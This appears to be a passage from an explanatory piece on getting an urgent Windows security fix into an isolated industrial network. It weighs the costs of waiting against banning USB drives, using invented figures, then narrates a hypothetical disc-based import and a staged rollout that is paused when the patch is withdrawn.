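Suppose Microsoft releases an urgent fix on Wednesday 3 February for a flaw that attackers are already using. Like the one Stuxnet used, the flaw lets an attacker's code run when someone views the contents of a USB drive. If the utility waited for its next regular import, the fix would not reach the last machine until 24 February.

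Vulnerability ratings designed for connected machines are a poor guide to what counts as an emergency on an isolated network. A web-server flaw that must be patched within three days on a connected network may be almost impossible for an attacker to reach on an isolated one. The flaw discussed here matters because engineers bring in files on USB drives every week.

If the daily chance of compromise rose to 0.2%, waiting 21 days would cost about $200,000 in expected losses. Banning USB drives for those 21 days would prevent most of that loss but cost $42,000 in lost work, at an invented $2,000 a day. An emergency import with a two-day ban would cost about $8,000, including staff time and the risk of a bad patch.

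The owner bans the drives at 10 a.m. To bring the fix in without them, the technician burns it to a write-once disc and reads the disc on a Linux machine, which the Windows flaw can't affect. The security officer waives the usual one-week wait but still requires the signature check, the scans and the hashes. By early evening the fix is in the internal repository, and four test machines run it overnight.

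On Thursday at 8 a.m. the owner approves installation on the rest, and the deployer starts with 20 of them. At 10 a.m. Microsoft withdraws the fix because it stops some PCs from opening encrypted files. The deployer cannot detect this and would start on the next group at noon. A colleague in the office sees the notice and phones the administrator on duty inside, who pauses the rollout with 24 machines patched.

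Removing the fix from those 24 machines would reopen the flaw, so the owner leaves it on the ones that can still open their files and rolls back the others. The USB ban stays in force until a corrected version arrives by the same route.
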